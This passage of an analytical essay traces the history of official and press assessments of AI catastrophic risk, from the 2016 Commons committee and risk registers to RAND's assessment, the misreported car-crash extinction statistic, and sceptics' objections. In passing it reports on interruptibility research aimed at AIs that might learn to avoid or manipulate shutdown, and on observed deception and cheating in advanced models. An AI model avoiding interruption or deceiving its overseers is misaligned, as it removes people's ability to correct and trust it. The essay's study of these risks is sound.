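The Machine Intelligence Research Institute nevertheless called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the government had acknowledged the debate and recommended research. In December the White House followed with *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), to which the Council of Economic Advisers and four other offices contributed.

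### The Commons committee

The other report of 12 October 2016 was *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, by the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The committee began its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses.

The MPs noted in their introduction that people disagreed about whether general AI was possible and when it might arrive. They quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two colleagues, who had warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The MPs did not endorse or dispute the warning. Their conclusions covered other issues, including bias, privacy, accountability and the difficulty of understanding how a program reaches its decisions. The committee's interim chair,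 Tania Mathias, told the press that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, according to Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

One of the witnesses was Owen Cotton-Barratt, the lead author of that year's assessment of global catastrophic risks. The committee mostly quotes his evidence about the present. He said that nobody really knew how AlphaGo was better than the best human player, asked for more transparency, and discussed the privacy of medical records. The MPs chose which remarks to quote, so the selection shows what they found useful more than what worried him most.

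The report still treated parts of the control problem as engineering questions. Several witnesses explained that normal methods of checking software work poorly for a system that keeps learning after release, because its behaviour changes. The MPs also mentioned that DeepMind and Oxford researchers were developing a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI without it learning to avoid or manipulate the interruption. Omohundro had raised the same problem with his chess robot, but a committee could discuss the switch without deciding whether superintelligence was possible.

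The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field. It recommended a permanent Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose work would include advising the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Project, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute had jointly asked for something similar. Their model was the philosopher Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of fertility treatment. The researchers most worried about the long run helped to shape the committee's main proposal for AI, although the MPs justified it mostly by present problems.

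### National risk registers

Governments also publish lists of emergencies they prepare for. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute asked governments to include unprecedented technological risks. Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008, but AI did not appear in it until 2023, according to Tech Monitor.

That omission is only weak evidence of what officials believed. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the external version of a more detailed security assessment, so officials may have considered AI without publishing anything about it. Registers also serve emergency planners, who need scenarios they can prepare for, such as a flood that cuts off a town. In 2015, nobody could write such a scenario for an AI system that did not exist.

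When the assessments did mention AI, the dangers they described were fairly modest. Tech Monitor mentions harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. In the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, officials expected generative AI to amplify existing risks rather than create wholly new ones by 2025.

The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025, was the country's first assessment devoted to medium- and long-term risks. It covers 26 of them, while the register concentrates on acute risks. AI has its own entry, as do cyber security, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

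The term "chronic" seems similar to the "longer run" of the 2016 assessment, but it fits some AI dangers better than others. Unemployment or a gradual loss of human influence would build up over years, but a sudden loss of control over an AI system would be an emergency and so belong among the acute risks. In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

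The government added seven risks to the register that July, including interference in British democracy and several cyber threats. Reporting on the update, Defence Online (2026) describes AI as making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. The House of Lords Library tells members that experts have identified theoretical ways humans could lose control of AI, but that the likelihood and impact are uncertain.

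### The American law of 2022 and the RAND assessment

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which had support from both parties and required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment of such dangers. The Act, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale.

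Bostrom's definition of existential risk was broader than the Act's, since it also covered a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Under the Act, a world in which people survived but had permanently lost all power to AI would be a global catastrophe at most. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a global catastrophe, so it is debatable whether Covid-19 qualified, but the pandemic clearly fell short of the 2016 threshold of deaths among a tenth of humanity.

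RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for government, carried out the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined six dangers: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. All six were among the twelve risks that Pamlin and Armstrong listed in 2015. Of the four they had called emerging, only AI still had its own entry. RAND left out nanotechnology, although respondents to the Oxford poll had rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction. Engineered pathogens could still come under pandemics.

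The chapter on AI covers how AI might contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of government, the economy and infrastructure, as well as how humanity as a whole might lose power. This is much closer to the Global Priorities Project's 2017 view, that AI could make other dangers worse, than to Pamlin and Armstrong's picture of a single machine that takes over.

In an October 2024 newsletter, RAND reported that overall global catastrophic risk had risen in recent years and would probably rise further in the coming decade. It expected the danger from supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets to stay constant, so the increase must come from the other four hazards, all of which people can create or worsen. On its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* page, RAND promises estimates of likelihood only "where feasible".

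## Press coverage and the car-crash statistic

Officials mostly set the extreme dangers aside, but newspapers and magazines covered them extensively. The assessments of 2015 and 2016 each prompted a burst of stories. Several of the 2016 stories were about a statistic that compared human extinction with car crashes and relied on an economist's assumption as if it were an estimate.

### AI in the headlines

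Of nine headlines on stories about the two assessments, two put AI first and seven did not mention it. This sample is too small to measure the coverage as a whole, but it gives little support to the idea that the press reduced both reports to stories about robots.

Coverage of Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report began around 13 February. The Financial Times article *Twelve ways the world could end* (2015) raised the question of a supervolcano first, then a robot takeover. It called the report the "first serious scientific assessment" of the gravest risks, although Bostrom and Cirkovic's book had covered much of the same ground seven years earlier. Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (2015) began with climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid before mentioning AI.

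Some outlets misunderstood the list. The Independent's *The 12 terrifying ways researchers think human civilisation is most likely to end* (2015) presented it as a list of the most likely disasters, but it included an asteroid, which Pamlin and Armstrong gave about a 1 in 770,000 chance of causing an infinite impact within a century. Slashdot's *Oxford University Researchers List 12 Global Risks To Human Civilization* described nuclear war and extreme climate change as "topping the list". They came first on the page, but Pamlin and Armstrong's highest figure for the probability of an infinite impact was 10%, the top of their range for AI.

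That figure makes the headline of The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* (2015) defensible, and the story also mentioned that AI could help against many of the other risks. Sophos (2015), a computer security company, went further and presented the report as one more warning about AI from "sober, intelligent, technology literate people". Leading with AI also roughly matched what many of the Oxford researchers feared most. The Financial Times reported that a runaway superintelligence topped the Future of Humanity Institute's own list of existential threats.

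The New Statesman made fun of the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. Its writer thought that a short conversation with Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, would calm anyone's fear of a robot uprising, and that politicians were a much bigger danger. Although Siri was a fair example of what AI could do in 2015, Pamlin and Armstrong expected the danger to come from machines nobody had built yet, so Siri's limits were poor evidence against it.

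The Daily Mail's headline on the 2016 report, which warned that killer robots, asteroids or pandemics could wipe out humanity within five years, is harder to defend. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had put AI in the middle of their three tiers for that period and asteroids in the lowest. The headline also referred to the death of everyone, while their threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity. A post on the blog Skeptical-Science complained that the newspaper had readers worrying about the wrong things, since the report's grid placed a natural pandemic among the most probable and most harmful risks.

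Other outlets made the same mistake about extinction without mentioning robots. The International Business Times listed climate change first among five threats that it described as most likely to drive humans to extinction.

### How an assumption became an estimate

The car-crash statistic began with the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government and published in 2006. Economists usually discount the future, which means that they count a benefit for less the later it arrives. At 5% a year, a benefit that arrives in 100 years counts for less than 1% of the same benefit today. Stern's team objected on ethical grounds to giving people less weight merely because they will live later. They accepted one reason for doing so, which was that humanity might have died out by then, and they assumed a 0.1% chance of this each year. Leaving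 aside a separate adjustment for future people being richer, someone living a century from now then counts for

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90.5%

as much as someone alive today. The team needed some number to make the model work, and nobody had measured this one. As a permanent forecast it would be very gloomy. It implies only about a 1 in 22,000 chance that humanity will last another 10,000 years, although farming is already about that old.

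The fullest account of what happened to the number is Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*. Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, wrote it on 10 May 2016 in reply to Faye Flam, a Bloomberg News journalist who was preparing an article on the dispute. Her editors decided not to run the article. Sandman gives the events in this order:

1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote in the 2016 report that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. Elsewhere they made it clear that nobody could estimate this risk robustly.
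2. A full-page quotation in the same report turned the suggestion into an estimate. It told readers that, "if this estimate is correct", an extinction event was more than five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person.
3. On 29 April, Robinson Meyer made the comparison the centre of a story in *The Atlantic*. The subtitle quoted it without the "if".
4. Somebody posted a scathing critique on Tumblr, a blogging site, pointing out that Stern had only assumed the 0.1% for the purposes of a model.
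5. The Global Priorities Project published errata that accepted the criticism and linked to it. The critic and the project still disagreed about how far the distortion had been deliberate.
6. *The Atlantic* changed its text and added a note explaining that the number was a modelling assumption. The note gave the assumption as a ".01 chance", or 1%, which is ten times too high.

All of this took at most eleven days. Sandman thought the project had done as much as anyone could reasonably expect to put things right. He also knew of an earlier case. In 2004 Marty Meltzer, an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, entered a set of assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic into a computer program, which produced a figure of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. Many journalists then reported this as the agency's prediction of deaths from bird flu.

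Meyer's original story in *The Atlantic* had already made the source of the 0.1% hard to follow. It first mentioned climate change and accidental nuclear war, then introduced the Stern figure as an estimate, and then attributed the resulting 9.5% for the century to the Global Challenges Foundation. HughPickens.com, a reader who summarised the story for Slashdot in *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, combined these into a claim that the Foundation put the risk from climate change or nuclear war at 0.1% a year. BioEdge attributed the finding to "the Oxford experts' calculations".

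Geier (2016) repeated the figure in the Fortune article *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die in an Extinction Event* on 4 May, the day Flam wrote to Sandman about the controversy. The article was still online without a correction in 2026. It also misstates a lifetime risk of 1 in 120 as 1.2% instead of 0.83%.

The disputed figure covered human extinction from every cause, and Stern's team did not divide it among particular dangers, so it was not an estimate of the risk from AI. Geier gave climate change, a collision with an object from space and nuclear war as examples, and did not mention AI.

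Numbers still change their meaning as people repeat them. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister Andrew Leigh defined extinction as the complete loss of the species and gave Toby Ord's one in six as the odds of it this century, but Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that leave survivors. Leigh did warn that such probabilities cannot be specified the way an insurer would.

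### Working out the comparison

Even someone who accepts the 0.1% annual risk of extinction has to compare the two risks over the same period. *The Atlantic* reported that one American in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year, and one in 120 over a lifetime. The lifetime figure corresponds to about 79 years at the annual rate, roughly an American's life expectancy at birth, while the 9.5% risk of extinction covers 100 years. On these figures, extinction is more than 11 times as likely as a fatal crash, but part of that gap comes from the 21 extra years.

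| Period | Extinction, assuming 0.1% a year | Fatal car crash in the United States | Extinction ÷ crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 0.011% | 9.4 |
| 43 years | 4.2% | 0.46% | 9.2 |
| 79 years | 7.6% | 0.84% | 9.1 |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 1.06% | 9.0 |

Over equal periods of any length, the ratio is about nine. Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* used a ratio of "at least 9.5", which is close to the single-year ratio.

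The report's "more than five times" probably came from worldwide figures, since it referred to a typical person rather than an American. Road crashes were killing about 1.25 million people a year worldwide, or 0.017% of the population, and the assumed annual risk of 0.1% is nearly six times that. Meyer applied the factor of five to "the average American", for whom the same assumption would have given a larger factor.

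### Mehta's objections

Salil Mehta, a statistician who had led the analytics team for the US Treasury's bank rescue programme, attacked the arithmetic. *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article* never mentions that the 0.1% came from an assumption about discounting, but most of his five objections would apply even if the figure had been a real estimate.

Mehta's first objection is sound, because people alive today will not, on average, live another 100 years. He puts remaining life expectancy at 43 years for Americans and 37 for Indians. Over 43 years, a 0.1% annual risk adds up to 4.2%, less than half of the 9.5% in the headlines. But the shorter period also reduces the risk of dying in a car crash, as the table shows, so the correction hardly changes the comparison.

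Mehta then argues that catastrophes that happen once every few centuries must have a low risk in the early years and a higher one later. This does not follow. If someone rolls a 1,000-sided die once a year, and one side means disaster, the chance of disaster is 0.1% in the first year and, if humanity is still there, 0.1% in the hundredth. The chance that disaster has already happened does rise, from 0.1% after one year to 9.5% after a hundred, and Mehta seems to have confused this cumulative risk with the yearly one. A yearly risk can increase over time, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expected for emerging technologies, but that needs a reason specific to the danger, other than its rarity.

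This mistake accounts for most of his revision. Mehta multiplied 0.1% by one third for the supposed slow start and by two thirds for shorter lives, and got about 0.02% a year. He concluded that extinction was then no more likely than a fatal car crash. The second adjustment is also wrong, because a shorter life reduces the number of years a person is at risk, not the risk in each year. He also applied it only to the risk of extinction.

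The other three objections matter less:

- Someone who dies in a catastrophe can no longer die in a crash, so the two risks are not completely separate. This is true, but at 0.1% a year it would lower the lifetime risk of a fatal crash by only about 4%.
- Rounding to a single digit can hide large differences. If 0.1% stood for anything between 0.05% and 0.15%, the risk over a century could be anywhere from 4.9% to 13.9%. But Stern's team chose 0.1% as an assumption, so there was no more precise measurement behind it.
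- The report considered unlikely cases, such as 6°C of warming. An assessment of catastrophes has to look at unlikely cases, although it should also make clear how unlikely they are.

Mehta also accused the Oxford researchers of cheating by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 15% of the world's population to 10%.

History is a better starting point than the Stern Review for estimating risk, but only for disasters smaller than extinction. According to *The Atlantic*, experts could confirm only two events in the past 2,000 years that killed at least a tenth of humanity, both of them plagues: the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. That is an average of 0.1% a year, which happens to match Stern's assumption. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.4%.

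However, most people would survive a disaster of that size. If each one kills 10 to 17% of humanity, then at the average frequency a typical person has a 0.010 to 0.017% chance of dying in one each year. That is about the same as the risk of dying in a car crash, so Mehta's conclusion may be roughly right for catastrophes on this scale, even though his reasoning was wrong. The calculation does not apply to AI, because both events were plagues. It also cannot be used to estimate the risk of extinction, which, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, would require something historically very improbable or entirely new.

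### Sandman on why people exaggerate or dismiss such risks

Sandman thought the report's main point still held despite the error. People wear seat belts even though any one journey is very unlikely to end in a crash, and Farquhar had used the same comparison in *The Atlantic* to argue for preparing against global catastrophes. That argument does not depend on the 0.1% figure, and neither did the measures Farquhar suggested to Meyer, which included ways of producing food quickly with little sunlight and an official to represent future generations.

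The argument still requires the probability of extinction to be more than negligible. If the annual chance were below about 0.017%, extinction would cause fewer deaths per year, on average, than road accidents do worldwide. Extinction might still deserve more attention because it would also prevent all future lives, but that argument is separate from the one about seat belts. The claim that extinction is more likely than people think lost its main numerical support when the 0.1% figure turned out to be an assumption.

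Sandman was more interested in why people react so differently to disasters that are terrible but unlikely. "Terrible" suggests taking precautions and "unlikely" suggests not worrying, and he thinks people find it hard to keep both in mind. They tend to settle on one and ignore or dispute the other. Which one they choose depends mostly on what he calls outrage, meaning how much a risk frightens or angers them.

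In one of his examples, hazard A kills 50 people a year in different parts of a country. Hazard B has a one-in-ten chance of killing all 5,000 people in a neighbourhood at some point in the next decade. The average is the same, since 0.1 × 5,000 ÷ 10 = 50 deaths a year, but people will probably tolerate A and not B. Catastrophes provoke more outrage because they are sudden, unfamiliar and memorable. That should make people exaggerate global catastrophes, and Sandman gives five reasons why they often dismiss them instead:

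- The fear may be too much to bear, so they deny it.
- They may believe that nothing can be done, or nothing that they could do themselves.
- They do not feel responsible, as they do when driving a car.
- They may treat "extremely unlikely" as "impossible", especially if the disaster would be worse than anything they have heard of.
- They may dislike the remedy more than the danger. People who enjoy their cars have a motive to doubt climate change, and Sandman expected the promised benefits of AI to make people reluctant to think about an AI takeover.

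This account can explain almost any reaction after the fact, because too little outrage and too much can both lead to inaction. Sandman based it mainly on forty years of advising companies, governments and activists. It does make one testable prediction, that teaching people the statistics will do "shockingly little good". He considered trying to teach them the fundamental error of both the report and *The Atlantic*, more serious than the misused number.

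Later research gives that prediction some support. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. Reasoned arguments barely changed how important they considered it. If that is typical, readers who believed the 9.5% figure in 2016 would still have put other problems first.

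## Objections to putting AI on the list

People distrusted these assessments for reasons besides journalists' mistakes. Several leading AI researchers thought AI did not belong on a list of global catastrophes. Other critics objected to the effects of such lists, or to the way a small group of people drew them up.

### Whether the danger was too remote

Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Stanford and Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known objection. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not try to stop overpopulation on Mars. People might one day overpopulate Mars, but nobody could do anything useful about that yet. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added that nobody had even landed there.

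Ng thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and he cited machine translation as evidence. The best programs had processed nearly all existing English texts with Chinese translations, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of that. He guessed that a dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he worried more about job losses. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng made both points again at a conference the following March.

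Ng was right that machines learn differently from people, since language models still need vastly more text than a person does. But the difference did not hold them back for long, and they now translate well between English and Chinese. He may also have been right that new algorithms were needed. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, two years after the interview.

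Ng's objection can be answered even if human-level AI is far off. The World Economic Forum published *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in 2014, a few months before his interview. The paper predicted human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but argued that research should begin anyway because making such systems safe would take several decades of work, as managing climate change does. Overcrowding on Mars would develop slowly enough for settlers to see it coming and stop new arrivals, whereas a loss of control over AI might be sudden and permanent. By 2016, despite the claim that nobody could do useful work yet, researchers at DeepMind and Oxford were designing a safe way to interrupt an AI.

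*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, and the report's panel of 17 experts did not expect anyone to do so soon. Each use of AI still took years of specialised research. The panel also thought that a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible.

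The main finding is compatible with the assessments because it covers only "imminent" danger, and they had listed AI as an emerging risk rather than a present one. The panel also had a much narrower task than Pamlin and Armstrong. It looked at life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and left out military uses. Its forecasts were too cautious in some areas and too optimistic in others. It did not foresee that a single system would soon handle thousands of different tasks, but it expected self-driving cars to make traffic jams obsolete by 2030, which looks very unlikely as of 2026.

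That same month Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He relied on a March 2016 poll in which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence contacted 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for long records of important work. It gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked a single question, which was when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 fellows (41%) who replied.

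| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he could count 74 of the 80 fellows as unworried. Stuart Russell, who was one of the 80, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had not asked about danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried anyway. The same results could have supported a headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Dafoe and Russell also argued that if governments could ignore a danger because it was 25 years away, they could ignore much of climate change too.

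Their point was well supported, but their own evidence about expert opinion was weak. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, which, unlike Etzioni's, asked a suitable question. More than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. But only 29 people in that group, the one that mattered most, had replied. That was fewer than had answered Etzioni's survey, and "more than half" of them could mean as few as 15.

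Dafoe and Russell also answered the complaint that people who warn about AI forget its benefits. They argued that an engineer who studies how a nuclear reactor might melt down is not forgetting that reactors produce cheap electricity. They also cited Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but experts have also rightly dismissed many technologies.

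In his November 2016 reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left the rest of the disagreement to be settled later.

The sceptics of 2016 were not entirely independent of one another either. Etzioni sat on the Stanford panel. The panel's study grew out of the 2009 meeting whose participants had doubted an intelligence explosion, and Eric Horvitz, who organised that meeting, was on the committee that oversaw the study. The meeting and Etzioni's poll were both conducted through the same professional association. Anyone who discounts the Oxford reports because their writers knew each other has similar reason to discount the sceptics' views.

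### Where the sceptics stand now

The first row of Etzioni's table was correct, since no AI met Bostrom's definition by March 2026. The 25-year period ends in 2041. In 2020 Etzioni published a list of "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was near. According to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, they included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that could set up their own learning problems, and success at limited tests of language understanding such as Winograd schemas. In a Winograd schema, a program must work out who a pronoun refers to, such as "she" in "Anna thanked Beth because she had helped". Language models now do this easily, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, although the taxis cannot yet drive everywhere a person can. Etzioni was still skeptical in 2023, when he told *The New York Times* that "hypothetical" was a polite word for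 talk of existential risk.

Ng has also kept his view. In a 2023 interview with the *Australian Financial Review*, he accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to get laws passed that would hurt competitors who give their models away.

Successive reports from the Stanford study have given more weight to AI's risks, though each review has a new panel. ActuIA (2021) quotes the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who saw "much greater concern" about risks in the second report than in the first. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the twelve main conclusions of the third report, published in 2026. One is that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging. The panel also concluded that few people had predicted AI's current state even five years earlier.

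Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is the most prominent researcher to have changed his estimate of when human-level AI could arrive. He and others had expected it to take decades or centuries, but in 2023 he told the US Senate that it could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. He now chairs the International AI Safety Report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he describes early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models as concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year".

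*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and the top AI companies, who were divided over both the risks and the timing of AI that improves itself. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who remains sceptical, cautions in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that recent results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. His notes also record opposing views. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development.

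The objection that AI is too remote to think about is therefore much weaker than it was. The separate claim that extinction from AI is very unlikely does not depend on timing.

### Whether the warnings spread fear and slowed research

Some critics thought the warnings themselves were harmful. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid technological progress, gives a yearly Luddite Award for what it considers the worst anti-technology idea. ITIF (2015) put forward ten candidates, including "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, and US states that had banned red-light cameras. The alarmists won with 27% of the public vote, according to ITIF (2016).

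ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, though he did not think either man was personally a Luddite and acknowledged that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk did. He complained that science-fiction scenarios frighten politicians and the public, who then support less research and adopt AI more slowly. The Stanford panel had a similar worry and added that fear might drive AI development underground, which would hinder work on safety.

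Gizmodo Australia replied that the open letter behind the Luddite Award nomination had asked for responsible oversight so that AI would benefit society. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published on ACM Ubiquity, a blog of the main professional society for computer scientists, called the whole award "dumb" and argued that not all innovation is good.

The prediction did badly, as investment in AI grew enormously in the decade after the award. The warnings may even have contributed to that growth. Musk and others had founded OpenAI in December 2015, a month before ITIF announced its winner, partly because they feared what AI might do in the wrong hands. Former OpenAI employees, some of whom had left over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. A critic could reasonably argue that warnings of catastrophe sped up the race they were meant to prevent.

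More recently, some people who build AI have asked for the means to slow it down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, saw a real risk that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, though they did not ask for an immediate halt. If governments act on requests like this, progress will slow, as ITIF feared. Whether that would be good or bad depends on how dangerous AI is, which ITIF's objection cannot settle.

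Steven Pinker argued more broadly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles helped to drive the nuclear arms race, and fear of nuclear weapons that Iraq did not have helped to justify the 2003 invasion. He also argued that people have limited money and can worry about only so much, and that if they hear often enough that humanity is doomed, they may see no point in making sacrifices for the future.

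The harm in Pinker's two examples came from what governments did in response. An arms race and an invasion are extremely costly mistakes, while the assessments of 2014 to 2017 mostly asked for research, international planning and entries in risk registers. Suppose that a $1 billion programme lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 740 million people by one in 100,000. On average it saves

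740,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 7,400 lives,

at about $135,000 each. Even if it worked only a fiftieth as well, the cost would be less than $7 million per life, which is within the range that US agencies accept for safety rules. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, the world would have lost $1 billion.

Pinker could answer that the "one in 100,000" is made up, and that if the disaster is large enough, almost any invented probability will justify almost any programme. This is a serious weakness of such calculations, and a reason for more caution as the proposed measures become more expensive, especially when they restrict people's freedom. Pinker had not changed his mind by his 2026 essay.

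### Whether the warnings drew attention from present harms

In October 2016, a few weeks after the Stanford report, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor who had served on the Stanford panel, argued in *Nature* that fear of AI's future effects was distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. That May, the news organisation ProPublica had examined a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would commit further crimes. ProPublica reported that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly labelled 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind the program disputed the analysis, but judges were already consulting the program at the time.

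Critics repeated this complaint after ChatGPT made the extreme warnings much more prominent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their view that a preoccupation with speculative futures takes attention from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. In the same article, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that merely asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The wording of a question can influence the answers, but the large 2023 survey he criticised also included questions about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, and more than half of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

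Seth Baum, who had helped to choose the risks for the 2015 report, tried to reconcile the two sides, which he called "presentists" and "futurists", in a 2018 paper in the journal *AI & Society*. He thought their disagreement mattered less than the division between people who build AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who want it to benefit society. He placed both presentists and futurists in the second group, and argued that they could work together to change the norms of computer science, find technical methods that make any AI more beneficial, and pass laws that apply to all kinds of AI. Baum advised futurists to emphasise near-term problems, because researchers and politicians were more interested in them.

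A rule requiring developers to let outsiders test their systems shows how this could work, since testers could check the same model for racial bias and signs of deception. The proposal helps less when the two sides want opposite things. Someone worried about a few companies controlling AI may want developers to publish their models for anyone to use, while someone worried about engineered pathogens may want access to the models restricted. Money is also limited, and a grant spent on one kind of research can't fund the other.

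For years, both sides argued about whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms, but neither measured the effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments that did, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about the benefits of AI. All participants then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

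Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, which holds that the public has a fixed amount of worry, so more worry about one danger means less about another.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is weaker evidence about the people Crawford and Calo had in mind, because it measured what members of the public said about their worries, not how funders or legislators divided their time. Reading a few headlines takes a minute or two, but a researcher who works on one problem for five years cannot use those years for another, and a parliament has only so many days for debate. Distraction may still happen among these groups, but the critics have not shown it yet.

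Some later studies avoid choosing between everyday harms and catastrophic risks by putting both on one list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about discrimination, privacy and fraud as well as weapons and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. PPC Land's report on the study, *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026), still argues that people have spent too long debating science fiction while slower harms build up.

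### Whether a small group chose the risks and the methods

Crawford had also observed, in a *New York Times* article in June 2016, that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence belonged to wealthy white men. She suggested that an AI that outcompetes humanity might be the greatest threat to them, but that people who already suffer discrimination face more immediate threats.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the methods of existential risk research in detail in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They thought the study of human extinction was vital, but that one school, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", had too much influence on it. This school combined transhumanism with the beliefs that the best future is the one with the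 most total happiness and that the far future matters more than almost anything else, a combination most people do not share.

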